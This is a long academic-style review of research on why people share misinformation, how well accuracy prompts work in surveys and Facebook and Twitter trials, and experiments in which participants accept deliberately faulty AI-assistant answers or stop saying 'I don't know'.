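Pennycook and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the popular claim that people value partisanship over accuracy, and cite Van Bavel and Pereira's identity-based model of political belief as an example of that claim. The most direct evidence for the claim comes from *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021), which linked survey answers from about 2,300 American Twitter users, with their permission, to what they had actually tweeted. People who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share fake news.

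*How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, a Brookings commentary by three of the researchers, reports that the users had posted 2.7 million tweets, of which 85,344 linked to national news sites. Just under 4 per cent of those links (3,269) went to sites with a history of publishing fake news, whereas half of the headlines in the survey experiments were false. Hostility to the other party strongly predicted who posted links to such sites, while political knowledge and the tendency to think analytically were largely unrelated to posting them.

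Hostility also predicted who shared articles from mainstream outlets, so the same motive could explain why people share both true and false news, without assuming a special lapse when the news is false. It could also explain why Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats. Osmundsen and colleagues analysed the tone of more than 500,000 headlines and found that centrist and pro-Democratic mainstream outlets were more negative about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones, while pro-Republican mainstream outlets were about equally negative about both. Only pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently harsher on Democrats. On this view, a Democrat who wants to attack Republicans can find plenty of material in the mainstream press, while a Republican who wants to attack Democrats has to look outside it, and neither is being careless. Reminding them about accuracy might change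 which articles they post, but their posts would be just as one-sided.

The argument's weakness is that the inattention account also predicts the correlation with hostility. Someone who despises the other party has more reason to share stories that make it look bad, and will share more of them whenever accuracy isn't on their mind. To separate the two accounts, we would need to know whether these users would still have posted the links after noticing that the stories were false, and their Twitter histories don't show this. The finding about analytical thinking doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns how people generally think, while the inattention account concerns what they are thinking about when they share, and even a reflective person can be distracted. PsyPost's *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter to hurt* (2021) quotes the researchers as being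 "reluctant to make strong causal claims" from correlational data.

*Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested the causal claim with an experiment. Participants played a game for money with a computer program posing as a member of the opposing party. In each of two rounds, the program gave them either $8 or nothing and mentioned their party as a reason. Some participants then rated the accuracy of one headline, as in studies 3 to 5. All participants said how likely they would be to share a set of true and false headlines from around the 2020 US election. The main analysis covers 785 people who shared political content on social media.

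Participants who had played against a generous opponent felt less hostile to the other party than those who had played against a mean one, but they were no less willing to share false news. If anything, their average willingness was 0.12 points higher on a six-point scale, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.05 points unlikely. This is only modest evidence against the idea that hostility drives people to share false news, because the game shifted feelings by just 0.15 standard deviations, and participants who hated the other party beforehand probably still hated it afterwards.

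The same experiment only weakly supports the inattention account. The accuracy prompt improved discernment by 0.14 points on the six-point scale, roughly half of the effect in studies 3 to 5, and this result is not significant after Calianos and colleagues correct for the number of tests they ran. They also found no effect in the broader group they had originally planned to analyse, which included people who share other kinds of news but not politics. They suggest that the people who don't share political news were describing something they would never do. That is reasonable, but the researchers in studies 3 to 5 still found the effect when they included such people.

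### Habit

Ceylan and colleagues argue that both sides pay too much attention to what people think about individual headlines. People get likes and comments for sharing on social media, and those who share often enough start to do it automatically when they see a familiar layout and a share button. If so, a reminder about accuracy may have little effect on the heaviest sharers, because they hardly decide whether to share.

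Their evidence comes from four studies with a total of 2,476 participants. They measured habit by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do automatically". In study 1, the most habitual 15 per cent of participants accounted for 37 per cent of the false headlines shared. They cite earlier research in which people who shared more false news also tended to share more true news. In their third study, people with strong habits shared more headlines that went against their politics than people with weak habits did, which is hard to explain by partisan motives. When the researchers compared rating headlines before sharing with rating them afterward, they found no sign that rating first helped people with strong habits more than people with weak ones. They concluded that thinking about accuracy does not deter habitual sharers.

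Clearer Thinking's *Report #12*, a 2025 evaluation of the paper from a project that checks psychology research, points out that this conclusion does not follow. If rating headlines first helped everyone equally, people with strong and weak habits would show no difference in benefit, but habitual sharers would still have improved. In the paper's chart, habitual sharers shared 30 per cent of false headlines when they decided whether to share first and 22 per cent when they rated first, with no change for true headlines. Clearer Thinking also tested the 134 most habitual participants separately and found no significant effect of rating first, but with so few people the test could easily have missed a real effect.

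The evaluation found many other faults in the same study. One of the four habit questions asked about reading news instead of sharing it. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, without screening out people who click at random. Anyone who clicked at random would have scored near the middle of the habit scale, well above this sample's average, and would have shared true and false headlines equally. Careless participants could therefore have looked like undiscerning people with strong habits. The paper refers throughout to a "weak habit" group, which contained nobody because its cut-off was a score of 0.87 on a scale that starts at 1. The sharing rates given for this group were extrapolations from the statistical model.

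The apparent effect of habit depends heavily on how discernment is measured. Ceylan and colleagues compared odds, which makes any given gap look bigger for people who share very little. In their model's estimates for this study, strongly habitual people share 42 per cent of true headlines and 26 per cent of false ones, against 13 and 3 per cent for weakly habitual people. They describe the weakly habitual group as 1.9 times more discerning. But if discernment is measured by subtracting the false percentage from the true one, as it is elsewhere, the strongly habitual group is more discerning, by 16 points to 10. Their finding about politics has the same problem, since the gap between friendly and hostile headlines was 29 points for people with strong habits and 18 for people with weak ones.

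Clearer Thinking used the raw data to count how often each participant made the right choice, either by sharing a true headline or by not sharing a false one. People with stronger habits did worse, but the rate of right choices was only 3.6 percentage points lower at the highest possible habit score than at the lowest. That is equivalent to about 7 points of sharing discernment.

Clearer Thinking decided not to repeat the study because the study's aims were too unclear to define a successful replication. The habit account has therefore not failed a replication. Ceylan and colleagues reject most of the criticisms. They say that the results hold without the faulty question and that they have since obtained similar results many times, including in studies with attention checks. They also object that the evaluation judged one study in isolation.

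Their fourth study is the most persuasive, and the evaluators found fewer problems in it. About 600 participants decided whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, a second earned points for doing the opposite, and a third earned nothing. All three groups then made 16 more decisions without rewards. The group rewarded for accuracy shared 66 per cent of the true headlines and 24 per cent of the false ones. The group that earned nothing also shared 24 per cent of the false headlines, but only 43 per cent of the true ones. Clearer Thinking corrected that last figure from the published 40 per cent.

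The prompts in studies 3 to 5 reduced false sharing and left true sharing almost unchanged, while the training increased true sharing and left false sharing almost unchanged, so the training does not seem to have worked like 80 accuracy prompts in a row. The participants seem to have learned to share more of what they recognised as true. It is less certain that this became a habit, because the test came straight after the training and lasted for only 16 headlines. If people also get into the habit of clicking "approve" on AI drafts, telling them afterwards which approvals were right may be worth trying alongside reminders, but these four studies provide no direct evidence on that.

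### More recent tests

Newer experiments have studied other groups, but their results are easy to over-interpret. In the first experiment in *Good news or bad news*, high school students showed no statistically significant preference for sharing true headlines over false ones. They preferred to share positive headlines rather than negative ones, especially among the false headlines, some of which were about miraculous rescues or generous donations. This resembles study 1 of Pennycook and colleagues, in which truth had little effect on sharing. But we can't tell from sharing decisions alone whether the students never thought about accuracy or were taken in by heartwarming stories.

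*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* comes closer to separating inattention from confusion. Chinese readers judged whether claims were true and said whether they would share them. They were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had wrongly judged it true. The researchers consider this consistent with inattention, but it looks more like confusion. Because the readers had to judge each claim, much like the rating group in study 6, they had little opportunity to forget about accuracy. The researchers caution that this procedure may have made readers pay more attention to accuracy than they otherwise would have. When people are already thinking about whether a claim is true, sharing seems to depend largely on whether they judge it correctly.

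## How well accuracy prompts work: pooled studies and platform trials

Studies 3 to 5 belong to a series of 20 American experiments with accuracy prompts that Pennycook, Rand and their collaborators ran between 2017 and 2020. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) combines all 20 experiments, with 26,863 participants in total, in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of their results.

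On a scale from 0 (least willing to share) to 100 (most willing), participants who saw no prompt gave false headlines an average of 34.1 and true ones 39.6. The prompts lowered the average for false headlines by 3.4 points, or 10 per cent, and had no significant effect on true ones. Discernment, the gap between the ratings for true and false headlines, rose by 3.8 points from a base of 5.3, an increase of 72 per cent, but was still only about 9 points out of 100.

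### What pooling one's own studies guards against

Most meta-analyses collect published studies, which tend to be the successful ones, so their averages are often too high. Pennycook and Rand pooled only their own group's work, which is called an internal meta-analysis. They analysed every experiment in the same way, including 11 they had never published, so they couldn't have inflated the result by omitting failures or by choosing the most favourable analysis for each study.

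Pooling does not correct faults that the experiments share. All 20 were online surveys that asked Americans what they would share. If participants guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly, pooling makes the estimate more precise without removing that bias. Pennycook and Rand set the inclusion rules after running the experiments but before pooling them, and did not preregister the rules. The rules look sensible, but they excluded 12 of 32 candidate studies, including five with participants outside the United States and two on a simulated social media feed that the team was still debugging.

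The most common prompt in the experiments was the single-headline rating from studies 3 to 5. Others asked participants how important it is to share only accurate news, told them that most people think this is very important, showed a 30-second video, or gave a few tips for spotting false news. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (2021) compared several of these prompts, and about a third of the participants in the meta-analysis came from its four rounds of data.

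| Prompt | Discernment without it | Gain in discernment | Relative fall in willingness to share false headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one headline | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.2% |
| Other prompts, with no headline to rate | 5.5 | 3.9 | 11.0% |
| Rating ten headlines, or rating combined with other prompts | 5.0 | 5.4 | 16.5% |

The heavier prompts seem to work better, although the rows come from partly different experiments with different headlines. The similar effects of such different messages also support the inattention account, since the messages have little in common beyond mentioning accuracy. The tips are less clear evidence for it, because they may also teach people something about recognising false news.

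The prompts had no statistically significant effect on inattentive participants. Eight of the experiments included questions to check whether people were reading. Among the third of participants who failed most of these checks, the prompts improved discernment by 0.7 points, compared with 3.9 points among the rest. People have to read a prompt for it to work, which also matters when the prompt is an advertisement in a feed.

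### A weaker replication

The first independent test was *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021). The three Cambridge researchers repeated the second COVID-19 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues as part of a large replication programme run by the Center for Open Science. Pennycook's team supplied new headlines to replace those that had gone out of date.

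The programme's rules required two stages, the first with enough participants for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. With 701 participants, Roozenbeek and colleagues found that discernment rose by only 0.5 points out of 100, which was far from statistically significant. They then recruited 882 more people so that they could detect an effect half the original size. In the combined sample, the gain was 1.5 points, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.7.

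The strength of this evidence depends on how one corrects for the second look at the data. Researchers who find no significant effect, then collect more data and test again, have two chances of getting a significant result by luck. The simplest correction is to halve the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The main result (p = 0.017) meets this threshold, but a version using slightly different software (p = 0.026) just misses it, and a simpler comparison of the two groups (p = 0.044) clearly misses it. Roozenbeek and colleagues preregistered no correction and described the effect as small but significant.

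Prompted participants in the replication were about as discerning as those in the original experiment. Unprompted participants were more discerning than their counterparts in the original, so the prompt had less room to improve discernment. People may have become more alert to false claims about the pandemic as it went on. The smaller effect fits the meta-analysis, in which prompts did less for sets of headlines that people already shared with more discernment.

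Roozenbeek and colleagues also noticed a change of hypothesis. The original team had preregistered a prediction that the prompt would reduce sharing of false headlines. The published experiment instead found that it increased sharing of true ones, and the article reported an improvement in discernment without mentioning the earlier prediction. The criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence against the effect, because the replication, studies 3 to 5 and the meta-analysis all found the pattern that the team had first predicted.

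### The dispute over Republicans

In the replication, the prompt improved discernment by 2.0 points among Democrats, which was significant, and by 0.8 points among Republicans, which was not. When Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the difference between the parties directly, it was not significant. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another just because the second group is smaller, and the sample had 486 Republicans and 1,097 Democrats.

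Roozenbeek, van der Linden, Steve Rathje and others argued in a 2022 letter to the journal *Psychological Science* that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on American conservatives. If they were right, the prompts would fail among the people who share more of the false news. Pennycook and Rand disagreed. They had found in their meta-analysis that the effect was weaker among Republicans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but that there was no significant party difference in samples that better resembled the public.

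The two camps then analysed the same data together in an adversarial collaboration. Cameron Martel led the work, with Pennycook and Rand on one side and van der Linden, Rathje and Jay Van Bavel on the other. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, published in 2024, pools 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. The analysis involved many debatable choices, such as whether to define a Republican by party, ideology or vote, and whether to exclude careless participants. The team therefore preregistered 70 models covering different combinations of these choices.

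Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 models, which contradicted the critics' claim that prompts do little or nothing for conservatives. But in half of the models the improvement was significantly smaller on the right than on the left, as it was for the most widely tested prompt, rating a single headline. Pennycook and Rand could no longer treat the party difference as a quirk of Mechanical Turk, but they could still say that it wasn't robust, because it depended on the choice of prompt, the definition of a conservative and the exclusion rules.

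The two sides also kept different views of which models were the critical ones, so neither had to concede the whole argument.

The 70 models are different ways of analysing the same survey answers, not 70 separate tests. Their agreement shows that the result for Republicans doesn't depend on one analyst's choices, but it doesn't show that Republicans would behave the same way on a real platform.

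### Private messages on Twitter

In study 7 of *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook and colleagues tested accuracy prompts on Twitter. They sent private messages prompting 5,379 users to think about accuracy. All had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two far-right sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy. Over the next 24 hours, the users shared news from better-rated sources. Most of them were conservative, and Pennycook and Rand later reanalysed the data and found no sign that the effect depended on ideology.

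The trial measured the quality of the outlets people linked to, so it can't show whether the individual stories were true. A private message is also harder to ignore than anything a platform would normally show to millions of people.

### Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial closer to what a platform might do. In January and February 2023, a team at Meta, Facebook's parent company, studied 33,043,471 American Facebook users. For half of them, it replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary ads per user over three weeks with accuracy prompts, such as a nine-second video encouraging people to "check for accuracy". The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own software had flagged it.

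In the hour after the first advertisement, 0.213 per cent of the control group shared misinformation, compared with 0.209 per cent of the prompted group. The prompted group's rate was 1.8 per cent lower in relative terms, a difference of 38 people per million. Across the 16.5 million prompted users, that amounts to about 620 fewer people sharing misinformation in that hour.

The 93.5 per cent of users who had shared no misinformation in the week before the trial had nothing to gain from the prompt. Among the 2.1 million who had shared some, the rate of misinformation sharing fell from 2.19 to 2.13 per cent, a relative reduction of 2.6 per cent. These users also posted about 3 per cent fewer pieces of misinformation, while their other posts fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 per cent.

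A separate academic team ran advertisements on Twitter between October 2021 and April 2022. The team showed users about three ads a day for 8 to 22 days and used 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them.

| Trial | People | Result | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, all users | 33,043,471 | 1.8% fewer people shared misinformation | Hour after first advertisement |
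| Facebook, shared misinformation in the previous week | 2.1 million | 2.6% fewer people shared misinformation | Hour after first advertisement |
| Facebook, all users | 33,043,471 | No detectable change | Three weeks |
| Twitter, recent sharers of low-quality content | 75,763 | 3.7% less low-quality content shared | 8 to 22 days |
| Twitter, no recent sharing of such content | 81,290 | No detectable change | 12 days |

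Only about 60 per cent of the Twitter users assigned to the campaign saw any of the advertisements. Lin and colleagues estimate the reduction among those who did at 6.3 per cent. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The sample size usually given for the Twitter trials, 75,763, leaves out the 81,290 people in the last row. Including them shrinks the reduction to 0.8 per cent, which is no longer significant. Lin and colleagues have a good reason for separating the groups, since a prompt can't stop people from sharing what they weren't going to share, and the Facebook results show the same division. But a platform that showed the advertisements to everybody should expect the smaller reduction.

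The Twitter measures are also rough. In two of the three experiments with recent sharers, the researchers counted links to low-rated websites, which also publish true stories. In the third, they counted hashtags associated with the 2022 truckers' protest in Ottawa. People can use a protest hashtag without making a false claim, so a drop in its use doesn't necessarily mean a drop in misinformation. The results were similar when the researchers counted low-rated links in all three experiments.

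### The heaviest sharers

A small number of people share much of the misinformation on social media. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they don't know how well accuracy prompts work on these people, because surveys may not reach them.

The Facebook trial included about 350,000 users who had repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation. In Lin and colleagues' counts, 5.99 per cent of these users in the control group shared misinformation during the hour, compared with 5.94 per cent in the prompted group. This difference could easily be due to chance. But the group is too small to rule out an effect like the one among other recent sharers, so the trial doesn't settle the habit account's prediction that reminders won't affect the people who share most automatically.

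### Why the field effects are smaller

In the surveys, prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10 per cent, about three or four times the reductions on the two platforms. Part of the gap arises because survey researchers know which headlines are false, whereas the platform trials relied on software and website ratings. These misclassify some posts, which makes any real effect look smaller. The platform prompts also ran as advertisements, which many users scroll past without looking.

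Meta's follow-up survey asked users whether they had thought about the accuracy of posts on Facebook in the previous 14 days. Between 38 and 48 per cent of the control groups said yes, and the advertisements raised this by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. These figures are uncertain because only about 2 per cent of users answer such surveys. But if the advertisements got so few more people to think about accuracy, a 2.6 per cent fall in sharing is about as much as anyone could expect, and a more noticeable prompt might have a larger effect.

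Another explanation is that misinformation on real platforms is more believable than the headlines in the surveys. In the meta-analysis, the less plausible a headline seemed, the greater the effect of the prompts (average correlation 0.77). A more noticeable prompt would not help with falsehoods that people believe.

Researchers can also mistake noise for an effect more easily in field data. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes two preregistered campaigns that targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video. The video was not an accuracy prompt, and it produced no meaningful change in what people shared. But the researchers could get statistically significant effects in opposite directions depending on whether they measured sharing over one hour, six hours or a day. The one-hour result on Facebook comes from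 a far larger sample and agrees with the Twitter trials of accuracy prompts, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

### How long a prompt lasts

The effect fades little within a survey. Eight experiments in the meta-analysis showed each participant 20 to 30 headlines and recorded their order. The gain in discernment was 6.5 points for the first four headlines and 4.5 points for the rest. Roozenbeek and colleagues found some support for a faster decline, with most of the effect on the first several headlines, but called their analysis exploratory. Both analyses cover only surveys taken in a single sitting.

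On Facebook, the totals no longer showed an effect after three weeks. Lin and colleagues point out that sharing varies a great deal over such a long period, but the trial was large enough to give a fairly precise estimate. About 13.4 per cent of users shared some misinformation, and the margin of error makes a reduction of more than 0.04 percentage points unlikely. This is what one would expect if each advertisement worked for about an hour and people saw three of them in 500 hours. It does not fit well with the idea that a few reminders teach people a lasting habit of thinking about accuracy.

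The Twitter campaigns had a steady effect from day to day while they ran. They don't show what happens after the advertisements stop, or whether users would still notice them after six months of exposure. For now, the evidence supports using frequent, varied prompts rather than occasional ones.

### Results from other countries

Researchers have also tested prompts outside the United States. In a 2023 study, Arechar and colleagues tried one on more than 34,000 people in 16 countries. Lin and colleagues report that it reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4 per cent on average, close to the American figure. But it did not improve sharing in countries where people were more likely to believe the misinformation, which is what the limited-attention model predicts.

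In Kenya and Nigeria, researchers recruited Facebook users to chat on Messenger with a bot that showed them posts about COVID-19. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports that accuracy prompts reduced sharing of misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9 per cent. Warning flags and suggestions of related articles, which platforms already used, had no effect.

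Other work is harder to compare. *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges* (2025) found that combined countermeasures made people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong less willing to share false news, but the combined result doesn't show how much a prompt would do alone. *Can shifting attention to accuracy reduce misinformation on social media* (2025) took the original COVID-19 experiments to China to repeat and extend them.

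### The American Psychological Association's verdict

The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al.), concludes that accuracy prompts improve discernment overall but that the effect is small and did not appear in every study. It calls the replication record "somewhat mixed" and finds the evidence on how long the effect lasts ambiguous. It also cites a study in which prompts had no effect on American conservatives or on far-right voters in Spain.

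None of the statement's eight recommendations calls for accuracy prompts. It recommends correcting false claims repeatedly and teaching people about manipulation in advance, often called prebunking.

The panel included three critics of the evidence for prompts, van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Van Bavel, but did not include Pennycook or Rand. Its section on nudges leaves out both the adversarial collaboration and the advertisement trials. Including the collaboration would have qualified the remark about conservatives, and including the trials would have added the largest body of evidence on real behaviour. Neither would have changed the panel's description of the effect as small.

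### What a small effect is worth

Prompts cost a platform little, and even a small percentage reduction can prevent many shares if the platform is large. Suppose users share false posts a million times a day. If the 3.7 per cent reduction from the Twitter trials held across all those shares, prompts would prevent 37,000 of them a day. The benefit could be larger still, because fewer people would see the false posts and be able to pass them on.

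Once Meta has identified a false post, its existing measures reduce sharing far more than accuracy prompts do. Lin and colleagues show that resharing almost stops after fact-checkers flag a post and Facebook adds a warning. But prompts also apply to the many posts that no fact-checker has looked at.

An office team might handle 200 AI summaries a month, of which 20 contain an error, and pass on half of the faulty ones. A reminder that reduced this by 10 per cent, as in the surveys, would stop one error a month. A 3.7 per cent reduction would stop about one every three months. Even then, the reminder could save more time than it takes. If staff spend three seconds reading it with each summary, that adds up to ten minutes a month, and a single uncaught error may waste 100 minutes.

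The team would struggle to find out whether the reminder worked. It would need about 1,560 faulty summaries with the reminder and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 per cent in the share passed on. At 20 faulty summaries a month, that would take 13 years, and detecting the smaller effect would take most of a century.

These calculations probably overstate how much the reminder helps, because their percentages come from studies of headlines, and a false headline is easier to spot than an invented sales figure.

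## Experiments on people who can ask an AI for the answer

Participants in the headline experiments had only their own judgement. Someone who uses an AI assistant is given an answer, often before forming their own, and must decide whether to accept it. Between January and July 2026, three groups of researchers published experiments on that decision. All three used assistants that were wrong at least half the time, so that they could see how people respond to errors.

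### Puzzles with a secretly faulty assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which a total of 1,372 participants each tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Every puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some work. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can check an answer like this with a little arithmetic, without looking anything up.

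The researchers put a version of ChatGPT next to each puzzle. Participants could ask it anything and then type any answer. Hidden instructions made the assistant give and briefly explain either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle.

Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 of them without an AI assistant. The other 238 had one and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

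People without an AI assistant solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant.

Participants who consulted the assistant when it was wrong accepted its answer 79.8 per cent of the time, but they would probably have made more than half of those errors anyway. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and participants without AI got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong. When the assistant was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points. Participants consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those puzzles, so if it affected only the people who consulted it, it caused about 27 extra errors per 100 consultations, compared with about 80 wrong answers accepted.

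Access to the assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for people working alone. Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool, such as a calculator, one part of a task and keeps thinking about the rest. Across the three experiments, participants who consulted a faulty assistant accepted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. Participants rejected the answer and found the right one 19.7 per cent of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent of cases, they rejected the answer but gave another wrong one.

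The data don't fully support these labels, because surrender is defined by how people think, but the experiments mainly recorded what they answered. If someone works on the bat-and-ball puzzle for two minutes, gets 10 cents and finds that the assistant agrees, they are counted as having surrendered, even though they scrutinised its answer and missed the error. Someone who accepts a right answer without reading the explanation isn't counted as surrendering. The term "offloading" also doesn't describe well someone who rejects the assistant's answer and does the sum themselves.

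Other research has the same gap. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI and checked whether each examined scepticism, verification or reliance. Ten examined only reliance. Such studies show how often errors get through, but not whether people failed at considering, verifying, detecting or acting. The same is true of Shaw and Nave's first study, although their next two changed conditions that should affect particular steps.

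### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people. Everyone had the assistant for all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on the puzzle without AI, and from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent on the others.

People under a time limit accepted 72.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 74.6 per cent among people with unlimited time. They followed right answers less often, 67.4 per cent of the time instead of 80.3, perhaps because some ran out of time before typing anything. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit made people less selective, but even people with unlimited time accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

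The time limit had a clearer effect on what people did after rejecting a wrong answer. In pooled data from all three experiments, people under time pressure replaced the assistant's wrong answer with the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than usual. They gave a different wrong answer 13.8 per cent of the time, about 8 points more than usual. Time pressure seems to have affected whether people could work out a better answer more than whether they doubted the assistant.

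Under the time limit, participants who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when its answer was right, far more than people with unlimited time and no AI, but 12.1 per cent when its answer was wrong.

### Pay and feedback together

In study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They recruited 450 people online and gave 238 of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also told this group immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

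| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the assistant's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the assistant's right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants overrode wrong answers more than twice as often as before, and right answers less often. The gap between the two override rates, the counterpart of sharing discernment, grew from about 8 percentage points to 34.5. The participants had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

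We can't tell whether the pay or the feedback was responsible, because everyone who received one also received the other. Pay gives people a reason to work harder, while feedback shows them that the assistant has just misled them and may also teach them that their first thought on this sort of puzzle is often wrong. Separating these effects would take two more groups, one with pay alone and one with feedback alone. The difference matters to employers because they can reward accuracy, but they usually can't tell staff within seconds whether an AI summary was right, and if they could, they would have little need for staff to check it.

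Much of the improvement also had nothing to do with AI. Pay and feedback raised accuracy by 21.8 points on the puzzle people attempted without an assistant, but by only 14.8 points when the assistant was wrong. Compared with having no AI, a faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the ordinary group and by 18.7 points in the group with pay and feedback. The larger drop could easily be due to chance, since each participant attempted only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the loss of accuracy caused by a faulty assistant.

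Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. In study 3, the assistant raised accuracy by about 17 points when it was right but lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong, even though participants received pay and feedback.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) took as their main outcome whether people would rather give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon or the vehicle a character drives in a comedy. Participants could always decline to answer.

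Marcoccia and colleagues wanted to make sure people weren't relying on the AI because its advice was good, so they chose questions and a model that would produce wrong advice. The questions were about film details that little online text mentions, so language models tend to guess. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Three better-known models that they tried in July 2026 all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore don't measure how often assistants make mistakes about films.

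The table gives the percentage of questions that participants declined to answer and the percentage they got right.

| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
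| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In study 1a, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so study 1b used three stored answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. The result was similar, and the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 44 to 3 per cent in study 1b.

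Neither of these studies penalized wrong answers, so participants had little reason not to type in whatever the AI suggested. Study 2 added an incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Everyone also rated their confidence after each question. The payments had no significant effect on how often people declined, with or without AI.

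The researchers suspected that people had forgotten about the money, or that the confidence question had encouraged them to guess. In study 3, they dropped the confidence question and showed paid participants the payment rule beside every question. People with AI now declined 8 per cent of the questions when money was at stake, compared with 2 per cent when it was not. Since unpaid participants saw no reminders, the study can't separate the effect of being reminded from the effect of being paid.

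In Study 4, participants saw the AI's answer automatically, as search engine users now often do, and the results hardly changed. Choosing to ask for advice therefore did not cause people to stop saying "I don't know".

None of the three experiments with payments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline. Where money had an effect, it was about as large with AI as without. Money was more useful in reducing reliance on AI. In study 2, paid participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. In study 3, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Paid participants also got more questions right when AI was available, which suggests that they were more willing to trust their own answers.

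Participants can decline without verifying anything. They only need to consider whether the answer might be wrong and act on that doubt. This design therefore comes closest to isolating the first step of the chain, and it rules out the time needed for checking as a reason for not declining. The isolation is incomplete because someone can consider whether an answer is right and conclude that it is.

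The payment rule makes it possible to work out when declining was sensible. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, giving it earns on average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \text{ cents}$$

so a person who wants to make money should answer only when $p$ is above one half. In study 3, participants with AI got 16 per cent of the questions right, declined 8 per cent and got the other 76 per cent wrong. At those rates, the average participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. The corresponding loss without AI was about 3 cents.

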